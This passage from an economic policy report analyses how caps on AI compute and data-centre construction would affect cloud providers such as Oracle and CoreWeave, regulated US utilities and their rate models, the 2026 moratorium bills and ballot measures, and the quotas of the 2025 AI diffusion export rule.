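| Amazon | About $220 billion | $578 billion | 3.1 |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $561 billion | 4.6 |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion | $664 billion | 8.6 |
| CoreWeave | $37–39 billion | $132.5 billion | 9.1 |

The comparison is rough because the years differ slightly, Amazon's spending includes robots and satellites, and Microsoft's and Oracle's backlogs include ordinary software. The ratios use cloud revenue for Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but total revenue for Oracle and CoreWeave. Even so, Oracle and CoreWeave have clearly sold much more future capacity, relative to their present size, than the other three, which have large businesses outside the cloud.

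Oracle and CoreWeave also rely more on debt. Oracle owes $125 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*, and it sold $20 billion of new shares in one quarter. CoreWeave owes about $47 billion, more than three times its annual revenue at the latest rate.

Microsoft can still pay for its data centres out of its income, but Amazon and Alphabet no longer can. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after capital spending in the quarter to September 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, was −$42.4 billion over twelve months. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of the cash its operations produced in the third quarter, and that it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. But Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash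 and securities, according to *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (IBTimes UK, 2026), so a few idle data centres would not endanger it.

Providers have lease commitments as well as debt. By February 2026, Oracle had signed $261 billion of further leases, nearly all for data centres, that did not yet appear on its balance sheet. Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026), which cites the company's filing, gives their terms as 15 to 19 years. That implies rent of roughly $15 billion a year, about half the current revenue of Oracle's cloud infrastructure business. If a cap kept those buildings empty, Oracle would still owe the rent unless the leases let it withdraw.

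Alphabet's commitments are larger, at $1.08 trillion, and some run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But Alphabet earns much more than Oracle and can use a data centre for its search engine or its own models if no customer wants it.

### The customers behind the backlog

A few AI laboratories, especially OpenAI, account for a large part of these backlogs. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog, which was then $625 billion. Most of OpenAI's share came from its promise in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The share may have fallen since then, because OpenAI has used some of the services and other customers have signed contracts.

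OpenAI accounts for a smaller share of Microsoft's current revenue than of its backlog. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the end of the quarter, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions.

Oracle's dependence may be just as great. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. If all of that is still in Oracle's backlog, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the backlog. Oracle's other customers include Nvidia, Meta, AMD and SpaceX's AI business. Much of Oracle's recent building has also been for OpenAI, which trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs there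 in the quarter to August.

CoreWeave depended on Microsoft for 62% of its revenue in 2024. It has since found other customers, including OpenAI, with which it had announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. Those contracts would be at most 17% of its present backlog.

Amazon and Google generally report their backlogs as single totals, so it is harder to tell how much they rely on Anthropic, which rents compute from both. Amazon (2026) reports that it also signed a new agreement with OpenAI in the third quarter. Its Bedrock service offers models from many developers, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years. If he is right, it should matter fairly little to Amazon which laboratory a limit hurts.

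The effect on a provider also depends on whether the limit applies to the provider or its customer. CoreWeave's backlog counts revenue that it will earn only if it delivers the service. If a cap prevents it from switching on new chips, it can't deliver, and its customers presumably wouldn't have to pay. If the law instead forbids OpenAI to train above some threshold, OpenAI may still owe the rent, and it can use the chips for inference. A provider that depends on OpenAI would lose most if the limit left OpenAI unable to pay at all.

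Some recent contracts move this risk to customers. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said that most of the new AI contracts the company signed in the quarter to August require customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Jumps After Strong Q1 Report*. In the example, if the customer brought the chips, the cloud company would risk only a $200 million building. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months of its results. But Oracle's new contracts came to a little over $30 billion, less than 5% of its backlog, so the older commitments still matter far more.

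### Neoclouds and Oracle

Oracle's recent growth and the neoclouds' income come mainly from renting out capacity, so these companies would seem to have stronger reasons than other cloud providers to oppose a cap. But in November 2026, when investors were worried that Democratic gains in the midterm elections could slow data centre construction, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst Brett Knoblauch thought that CoreWeave could benefit. Less new supply would raise the value of the capacity it already rents out, he argued, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

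His argument works best if the slowdown affects CoreWeave's competitors more than CoreWeave. The company's chief executive, Michael Intrator, says almost all its power is already online or permitted. If so, a ban on new permits would not affect most of its projects but would block later entrants.

A cap on the number of chips in use would affect CoreWeave differently, because the company has contracted for much more power than it uses. It had about 1.7 gigawatts in operation at the end of September 2026 and contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts. With its present capacity, CoreWeave would need nine years to earn the revenue in its backlog. If a cap let each firm grow by 50% a year, it would need about two and a half years to switch on all its contracted power, and longer if the cap counted operations instead of chips. Meanwhile, it would have to pay for some buildings that it could not fill.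 Higher rents could help, but most of its income comes from contracts whose prices it can't simply change. It would have needed 19% more revenue in the third quarter to eliminate its loss.

Neoclouds and Oracle would therefore probably accept limits on new construction more readily than limits on use, if the rules spared projects already under way. Smaller neoclouds with few permits have less to protect, so they would have more reason to oppose both kinds of limit.

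### Hyperscalers and their other interests

Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn money from AI in ways that give them conflicting interests. A cap on AI compute would slow the growth of their cloud businesses, which are large but do not make up the whole company. Azure brings in about 36% of Microsoft's revenue. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounts for 23% of Amazon's sales but 63% of operating income, so its share of sales understates how much Amazon has to lose. Google Cloud brings in 24% of Alphabet's revenue, and advertising brings in most of the rest.

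The cloud providers also own parts of the AI laboratories that rent compute from them. Microsoft holds 24% of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. If a limit reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft's stake would lose $24 billion, about two-thirds of its quarterly profit. Microsoft also reportedly receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, although neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft can therefore gain from OpenAI's sales even when OpenAI runs its models in another company's data centre.

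These stakes give a hyperscaler reason to care which laboratory a rule restricts. A rule that kept new laboratories from catching up with OpenAI could raise the value of Microsoft's holding, while a ceiling on training runs that restricted OpenAI first would lower it. The gains and losses can be large. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025, equal to more than half its operating income for that quarter.

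Amazon and Google increasingly sell chips too, so they share chipmakers' interest in growth. Jassy says Amazon will offer its Trainium chips outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. Google has already begun selling its TPUs directly, and the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, calls those sales a meaningful contributor to the business. Alphabet also has cash tied up in TPUs it has yet to sell. A cap would cost both companies more as they sell more chips to others.

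Google comes closest to supplying itself, because it has its own chips, data centres and models, and advertising income to pay for them. If a cap made compute scarce, Google could decide how much to rent out and how much to keep for its own models. Anthropic would then depend even more on Google, a competitor. Google still needs outside factories to make its chips. It also currently rents capacity from other clouds, and its finance chief expects this to reduce its profit margins.

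All three could also welcome some relief from the race to outspend one another, but neither Alphabet nor Amazon has acted as if it wants its spending limited. Alphabet plans to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027, even though its shares fell by about 10% after its third-quarter results. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

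### Limits that bind rivals

The largest cloud companies could gain from a cap if governments gave out permits in proportion to the compute each firm already owned. Suppose a worldwide cap had let the stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, grow by half. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of that stock, so they would have received permits for 7.1 million of the additional 10 million. An auction would give them no such advantage, though they would be among the richest bidders.

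A cap on each firm's compute growth would also affect the hyperscalers unequally. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at AWS, 48% at Azure, 103% at Google Cloud and 168% at CoreWeave. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue grew by 121% in its latest quarter. If compute grew as fast as revenue, a limit of 50% a year would not have affected AWS or Azure but would have held back the other three. Compute probably grows faster than revenue, so the same limit might hold back all five, though it would still restrict the fastest-growing firms most.

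Limits on foreign cloud companies can help American hyperscalers in a similar way. If an export quota keeps a foreign company from buying enough chips, its customers may rent from a hyperscaler instead. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put US chip buyers ahead of buyers in China. A hyperscaler loses this benefit when the quota also covers its own data centres abroad, which helps explain why Microsoft and Oracle objected to the country quotas in the diffusion rule.

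### The proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given cloud companies new duties but not limited how much compute they could sell. US providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers of their services do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough programme against abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.

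The checks would have cost providers much less than a volume limit. In the earlier example, spending $2 million a year on checks would reduce the company's profit from $84 million to $82 million, while a limit that idled a tenth of its chips would reduce it to $43 million. For a provider with many small customers, who often sign up within minutes using a credit card, the checks would cost more relative to each sale and might drive some customers away.

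Trade groups for cloud and software companies nevertheless objected. They argued that the checks would be expensive and intrude on customers' privacy, and that criminals could get around them with stolen identities. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. This last objection follows from competition between cloud providers, since the rule would have applied to American companies but not to many of their foreign rivals.

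At least one cloud company, Microsoft, supported the idea in principle. In May 2023, it had proposed that companies offering powerful AI know who their customers are, and that the government license the data centres that run the most capable models. Microsoft can meet such requirements more easily than a small competitor can, so self-interest may partly explain its support.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An earlier order, from January 2021, called for the identity checks and remained in place, so the department could still finish that part of the rule. There is little sign that the industry's objections stopped the proposal, so the case is better evidence of what cloud companies dislike than of how much influence they have.

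## Electric utilities and limits on data-centre construction

In most of the United States, only one local utility may deliver grid electricity to a data centre. A state regulator sets that utility's prices and bases its profit on how much it has invested. A ban on data centres would therefore hurt a utility mainly by removing a reason to build power plants and lines. Rules that make data centres pay more of the cost of building them threaten a utility much less, and many utilities have endorsed such rules.

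### How a regulated utility earns

Shareholders own most of the large US utilities. A state commission sets each utility's rates, or prices, so that it can expect to collect its allowed revenue:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the capital the utility has invested in plants and lines and has not yet recovered through depreciation. Customers repay operating costs, such as fuel and wages, with no added profit. The profit comes from the last term, which grows when the utility invests more.

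Suppose a utility builds $1 billion of new plant to serve a data centre. It borrows half the money at 5% and raises the other half from shareholders, who may earn 10% under the commission's rules. In the first year, lenders receive $25 million and shareholders $50 million, so the allowed return on the whole plant is 7.5%. If the plant lasts 40 years, depreciation adds $25 million a year. Income tax of about $13 million and operating costs of $37 million bring the total the utility may collect from its customers that year to $150 million.

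The shareholders' income shrinks as the plant ages. After ten years, customers have repaid a quarter of the cost, the rate base is down to $750 million, and shareholders earn $37.5 million. A utility must keep building to increase its profit, so it depends on growth more than its electricity sales alone suggest. If it stopped building, it would still earn a return on what it already owned.

Utilities also benefit from higher sales, because they generally keep the extra revenue if they sell more than the commission assumed when it last set rates. Southern Company owns Georgia Power and the main utilities in Alabama and Mississippi. It earned $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.7 billion a year earlier, after a hot summer and rising demand from data centres and manufacturers, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*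 (2026).

### Averch and Johnson's argument

In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that this kind of regulation leads companies to use too much capital. They assumed that the allowed return is higher than the return investors require. If the shareholders in the example would have accepted 8%, their $500 million earns $10 million a year more than they required. The utility then gains from every dollar it adds to the rate base, even when a cheaper method would serve customers just as well.

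For example, the utility might avoid building the new plant by paying factories $100 million a year to use less power when demand is high. Its customers would save $50 million a year. But the payments are an operating cost, so the utility would earn no profit on them, and its shareholders would give up their return on the plant.

The theory describes this as a discount on capital. An unregulated firm adds capital until the last dollar brings in just enough revenue to cover r. A firm with a regulated return acts as if capital cost only

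r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm's profit would rise if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. With r = 8%, s = 10% and λ = 0.5, the firm invests as if capital cost 6%.

The discount disappears if s equals r, and a utility whose allowed return is below r would rather not build. Economists who tested the theory on US power companies in the 1970s got mixed results. Regulators can also refuse a utility's request to build. In September 2026, North Carolina's commission rejected Duke Energy's request for gas turbines because of their "staggering" cost and doubts about whether they were needed, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects ComEd’s data center cancellation* (2026).

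Developers have announced many data centres that they may never build, and a utility that profits from construction has less reason to question their forecasts. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that the utility profit model complicates attempts to weed out such projects.

### Merchant generators and cooperatives

A merchant generator owns power plants and sells electricity at market prices, with no regulated return. If it has a 1-gigawatt plant that runs 8,000 hours a year, a price rise from $40 to $50 per megawatt-hour earns it an extra $80 million a year without building anything. It does best when demand grows faster than supply, so a ban on data centres would cost it money even if it had no plans to build new plants.

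Vistra, a large merchant generator based in Texas, forecast in late 2025 that its 2026 earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation would be $6.8 to $7.6 billion. It was planning only 860 megawatts of new gas-fired capacity in West Texas, according to Energy Central's *This is how the biggest energy companies are strategizing post-Q3*. Vistra also said that the Texas grid and PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., had enough spare power outside peak hours for near-term data-centre growth. Using that spare power would let Vistra's existing plants sell more and face fewer new competitors.

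An electric cooperative belongs to its customers, so it has no outside shareholders who would profit from building. A data centre that pays more than it costs to serve can lower the other customers' bills, but if it leaves early, they may have to repay the loans for the power lines built to serve it. One large data centre may use more electricity than all of a rural cooperative's other customers together, so the cooperative has good reason to ask for a large deposit.

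### Spending plans and expected demand

Several utilities plan record spending, largely because they expect demand from data centres. The table gives their capital plans and the new demand they report from data centres and other large users. Southern's demand figure comes from Zacks' *SO Q3 Earnings Beat on Data Center Demand, Outlook Raised* (2026), and Duke's figures come from Penrod's *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *GEV, D, CMS, AEP And PWR To Report Earnings This Week* (2026) covers American Electric Power (AEP), and Energy Central's *Energy earnings roundup* gives Exelon's plan from early 2026.

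| Company | Capital plan | Expected new demand |
|---|---|---|
| Duke | $103 billion | 15.4 GW in its pipeline |
| Southern | $85 billion over five years, possibly $100 billion | 21 GW under contract in 33 projects |
| AEP | $78 billion over five years | 69 GW described as contracted, through 2030 |
| Exelon | $41.3 billion | 18 GW that it considers highly probable |

The demand figures are not comparable, because a pipeline includes projects whose developers may never sign a contract. Duke had contracts for only 3 gigawatts in late 2025. Southern has another 7 gigawatts close to signing and more than 75 gigawatts of prospects. AEP's figure looks high even for contracted demand. It is nearly seven times the power that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales database would draw, although some of AEP's new customers will be factories.

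Southern's utilities are asking for bids to supply more power. If they end up building the plants themselves, Southern's plan would reach $100 billion. On the terms of the earlier example, the additional $15 billion would earn shareholders about $750 million in a full year. This estimate is rough because some of the plan covers businesses outside the regulated utilities, but it explains why Southern has a financial interest in who builds the plants as well as in how much power it sells.

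In Texas, the network company Oncor plans to invest $47.5 billion from 2026 to 2030, up from $36 billion in its plan of nearly two years ago. Its majority owner, Sempra, expects the next plan to be 20% larger, or about $57 billion, according to T&D World's *Oncor Executives Prep for 20% Pop in Spending Plans* (2026). Oncor also has 19 gigawatts of requests from customers other than data centres, equal to more than 55% of its record peak demand, though many will probably not go ahead.

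Data centres matter less to some other utilities. Analysts at Jefferies recommended Xcel Energy to investors who want growth without much reliance on AI, according to S&P Global.

### Bans and pauses in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version (H.R. 9442) in June. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece attacking the bill, says the ban covers sites above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling, and any site that develops or runs AI models at scale.

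The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, for instance, give each community a veto over data centres in its area, and ensure that data centres did not raise electricity bills. The bill also covers upgrades, so owners could not get around the ban by putting better chips in existing buildings.

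The House version had 20 Democratic co-sponsors by November. Republican representative Gary Palmer said a moratorium "would be suicidal for the country", according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s Congress under siege*. In July, the idea was still unpopular with many Democrats too, but the party won control of Congress in November. President Trump could veto the bill if both houses passed it.

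In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state agencies to suspend permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until they finish an environmental review, according to POWER, a trade magazine. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that legislation now on hold would require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

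Texas paused grid approvals. If developers responded by installing their own generators, Oncor would lose business while chipmakers kept their sales.

More states may follow, as fourteen were considering moratoriums or bans in July, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is almost 20 times the power draw of the AI chips in Epoch's database, so developers would probably have left much of it unbuilt anyway.

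### The ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centres, and reports disagree about how many restrictions passed. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, with 33 restrictions passed and six more likely to pass. It appeared the next morning, when five places had not reported any votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) said voters had passed more than 40.

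The side that wanted limits on data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms the overall result with a count of every measure.

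Twenty of the 27 ban or pause at least some construction: five are full bans, twelve are partial bans and three are six-month moratoriums. Many of the limits apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts. Nine of the 40 victories were in non-binding votes.

About half of the contests were in Ohio, where more than three-quarters of voters in the cities of Urbana and Hubbard chose a complete ban. But one town's ban may not cost a utility much, because the developer can move to another town the same utility serves. A statewide ban would remove that option, so utilities probably worry more about state politicians copying the towns.

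### What electricity companies said

*2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that after the elections, utility executives stopped boasting about their data-centre pipelines and began to stress other sources of growth, affordable bills and good relations with incoming officials. They did not cut their plans, and Duke kept its $103 billion programme. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, told investors, "I feel pretty confident about what we have in place" (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. eyes $100B spending plan*).

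Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, said the political debate was about how to support growth while sharing costs fairly and protecting communities, water and landowners. "Those are all things that we support", he said. He called the existing Texas laws constructive and hoped they would continue. Texas had just elected a new governor and changed control of one house of its legislature, and an analyst at BTIG said Sempra's answers had not fully reassured investors.

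Vistra's chief executive, James Burke, said the election results in Texas and elsewhere helped clarify the prospects for data centres. He also said that developers' speculation had inflated the queues to connect to the grid, especially in Texas, according to Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. Vistra can benefit if speculative projects disappear, because genuine customers may then connect sooner. A merchant generator with more plants under construction might have been more concerned.

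The Edison Electric Institute (EEI) represents shareholder-owned utilities. At a Politico conference, its president, Drew Maloney, said that agreements with large users could support grid investment while limiting the effect on rates. He also asked AI companies and developers to be more open with communities. T&D World's *EEI, Entergy Leaders Highlight Affordability, Grid Investment and Data Center Growth* includes no comment from him on a moratorium.

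In these remarks, none of the executives takes a position on the Sanders bill, New York's pause or the ballot measures, and Nye does not mention the Texas pause on grid approvals. They have reason to be cautious. A utility needs state officials to approve its rates and power plants, so attacking limits that voters had just supported would be risky. Executives also want to reassure shareholders, so their confidence on earnings calls is weak evidence that the limits would be harmless.

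The Data Center Coalition, a separate trade group for companies that build and run data centres, defends the facilities more openly. Cy McNeill, who directs its federal affairs, called them "not optional" and "foundational", and said the industry wanted to keep developing responsibly. The coalition's members have more to lose than utilities, because a utility whose data-centre customer cannot build may still sell its power to others.

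### Who pays for the grid

A new data centre may need its own substation, transmission lines and power plants. If the utility adds their cost to its general rates, households pay part of it, and they may pay more if the data centre closes early or never opens. Many states have therefore adopted large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contract terms for very large users. Southern's newer contracts include minimum bills that cover at least the full additional cost of serving the customer. They also require collateral and protect the utility if the customer leaves.

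Utilities need collateral because a developer that risks little can reserve power in several places and build in only one. In Illinois, the developer of a planned $20 billion, 1.8-gigawatt data centre gave ComEd, a utility owned by Exelon, a letter of credit for one dollar to back its contract. ComEd tried to cancel the contract, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the cancellation.

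In June 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). The bill would require state commissions to consider a common standard for data centres with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. The standard would require a data centre to pay "the full, incremental cost" of the plants and lines needed to serve it, even if it later stopped buying power. The data centre would also have to provide financial assurances or contributions before the utility started work. Commissions would have two years to decide and could reject the standard.

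The original bill covered any large electricity user. Industrial companies objected that it would put big steel mills at a disadvantage, so a House committee narrowed it to data centres. Davidson (2026) reports in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that the Data Center Coalition had supported the first version but complained that the second singled out its industry. Microsoft and Google had also endorsed the first version, and neither had publicly changed its position by late July.

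The coalition has a point, because a steel mill that needs 100 megawatts may require the same new lines as a data centre. Oncor's 19 gigawatts of other requests suggest that the problem is real. But data centres account for much of the growth and speculation that prompted the bill.

The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 in September. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to move forward in the Senate. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a separate bill on building permits, which would direct FERC to protect other customers from data centres' energy and transmission costs.

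Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026. They promised to provide or buy new power for their data centres, pay for the necessary grid upgrades, and pay for the power that utilities reserve for them even if they do not use it. They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, to make backup generators available during shortages.

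In July, the White House added 55 shareholder-owned utilities, 105 cooperatives and public power bodies, and 27 data-centre developers to a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills. The utilities include Duke, AEP and Southern, according to AP's *Trump Expands a Voluntary Pledge to Protect Consumers From High Utility Bills* (2026). By late November, the list had 327 organisations. No regulator enforces the pledge, but a utility can write similar terms into a tariff or contract, which then binds the customer.

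### Strict terms compared with a ban

The earlier example of the $1 billion plant shows why a utility can support these terms and still oppose a ban. Suppose that under general rates the data centre would pay $100 million of the plant's $150 million annual cost and other customers would pay the rest. Under strict terms, the data centre pays the full $150 million, even if it leaves. The table gives first-year amounts and assumes that operating costs stay the same if the data centre leaves.

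| What happens | Data centre pays | Other customers pay | Shareholders earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rates, data centre stays | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| General rates, data centre leaves | Nothing | Up to $150 million | $50 million or less |
| Strict terms, data centre stays or leaves | $150 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Ban before construction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

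If the data centre stays, shareholders earn the same $50 million whether or not households pay part of the cost. If it leaves and the utility was relying on general rates to pay for the plant, the commission might decide that the plant is no longer useful and remove it from the rate base. Strict terms protect other customers, and they also protect shareholders from this loss.

A ban would deprive shareholders of the $50 million a year, but they would keep the $500 million they would have invested. If they can earn 8% on it elsewhere, they lose only $10 million a year, which reflects the gap Averch and Johnson described between the allowed return (s) and the cost of capital (r). The utility might also spend the money on replacing old lines, which would earn the same allowed return. But its share price could fall by more than a $10 million annual loss would explain if investors had counted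 on years of data-centre growth.

A ban that comes after construction is much worse for the utility, which may be left with an expensive plant and no customer. The commission must then decide whether households or shareholders pay for it. Southern's customers had begun building more than 16 of their 21 contracted gigawatts by November, so a sudden ban could leave a lot of work unfinished. Collateral and termination fees would help, but a customer might argue in court that a ban releases it from the contract.

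If a data centre pays for a power line upfront, the commission will normally leave the line out of the rate base, and the utility's shareholders earn nothing on it. Under the Ratepayer Protection Act's standard, the data centre could provide either an upfront contribution or a financial guarantee. A utility should prefer the guarantee, because it can then invest its own money in the line and collect the return from the data centre.

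For the same reason, utilities have cause to dislike proposals that let data centres avoid the grid. Ohio and New Hampshire allow large users to buy power from outside suppliers, according to Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to require new data centres to use power sources separate from the grid. Chipmakers could sell as many chips under such a rule as they do without it, but a utility would lose much of its planned investment.

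### The evidence on household bills

Many voters support limits because they believe data centres raise their electricity bills. In a Heatmap News poll, 53% blamed new data centres for rising prices, up from 28% in August 2025. Research on past prices only partly supports this belief.

The Congressional Research Service found little evidence by May 2026 that data centres were affecting electricity rates in most of the country. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, compared states and found a slight but statistically insignificant link between data centres and fast price increases. A comparison of only fifty states can easily miss an effect that is large in a few of them. Developers also tend to choose places with cheap power, which could hide part of the effect.

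The consulting firm E3 reviewed more than ten studies and found no historical evidence that data centres raise household bills under existing rates. The Data Center Coalition, which released the review, had an interest in that result. But the review also attributed about half of a recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026), and this finding is more convincing because it hurts the coalition's case.

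Capacity prices are what PJM pays power plants to be available when it needs them. Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts of capacity and pays $100 a year for each kilowatt, or $10 billion a year. Data centres then add 5 gigawatts of demand, and the price rises to $150. Existing customers now pay $15 billion a year, although they use no more power. A merchant generator with 20 gigawatts of plants collects an extra $1 billion a year.

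The data centres in this example pay the market price for all their capacity, and they could also pay for every new line. The Ratepayer Protection Act would not prevent the $5 billion increase for everyone else, because it covers only the cost of upgrades. The White House pledge could do more if data centres added as much supply as they use, because there would then be no shortage.

New demand can also lower bills. If a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and a data centre pays $50 million towards them on top of the cost of serving it, other customers can pay 5% less towards those fixed costs. Entergy, which owns utilities in the South, has promised to make data centres contribute this way. Shelby Tucker, an analyst at TD Cowen, told clients that utilities increasingly need to prove that growth benefits existing customers, according to Utility Dive.

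Southern says it can already do so. It has committed to keep base rates flat in Alabama and Georgia until at least 2029, and Georgia Power is cutting rates by almost $50 a year per customer, according to Benzinga's *Southern Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The cut is about a tenth of the roughly $516 a year that six recent increases added to Georgia Power bills, partly to pay for a nuclear plant. The freeze also guarantees little after 2029, when regulators may have to decide how to pay for the plants Southern is building now.

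Forecasts are more worrying than past prices. The consulting firm ICF estimates that growing demand for electricity could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40% by 2030. Data centres would cause only part of that increase, because the estimate covers all growth in demand. Past prices are a poor test of such forecasts, because data centres used only about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected that share to double or triple by 2028.

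## The campaign against the 2025 AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. It also set quotas for most countries. Chipmakers and cloud companies had attacked the plan before it came out, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before exporters had to start complying. The quotas never blocked a sale, but they led the largest compute suppliers to explain publicly which limits they could and could not accept.

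### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their regulations.

Companies from the United States and 18 allies could keep buying chips without a licence. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from other countries. The buyer's headquarters mattered as well as the data centre's location, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany did not qualify.

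For China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, the bureau kept its existing rules, which already denied them most advanced chips.

The rule set a quota for every other country, about 120 in total according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. These countries included India, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, and EU members such as Poland and Greece.

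### The quotas in chips

The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. The table uses that figure to convert the main allowances into H100 equivalents.

| Allowance | Applies to | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
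|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota | One country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota with security assurances | One country, 2025 to 2027 in total | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | One company in one country | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

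A national quota of 50,000 H100s is about 0.25% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Quotas for 120 countries would add up to 6 million H100s, but most of those countries had no plans to buy close to 50,000, so the limit would mainly have affected the few that wanted very large data centres.

The quota covered the chips installed in a country. When an owner scrapped or resold a chip, it no longer counted toward the quota, so a country at its limit could still replace old hardware. The rule measured the quota in operations, so a chip twice as fast used twice as much of it.

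Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota, which covered only licensed chips. The exporter still had to collect a certificate from the buyer and notify the bureau of any shipment above about 200 H100s.

### Approved data-centre operators

Under the rule, a company that wanted more chips could apply for one of two kinds of approval as a data-centre operator, which meant accepting US security requirements.

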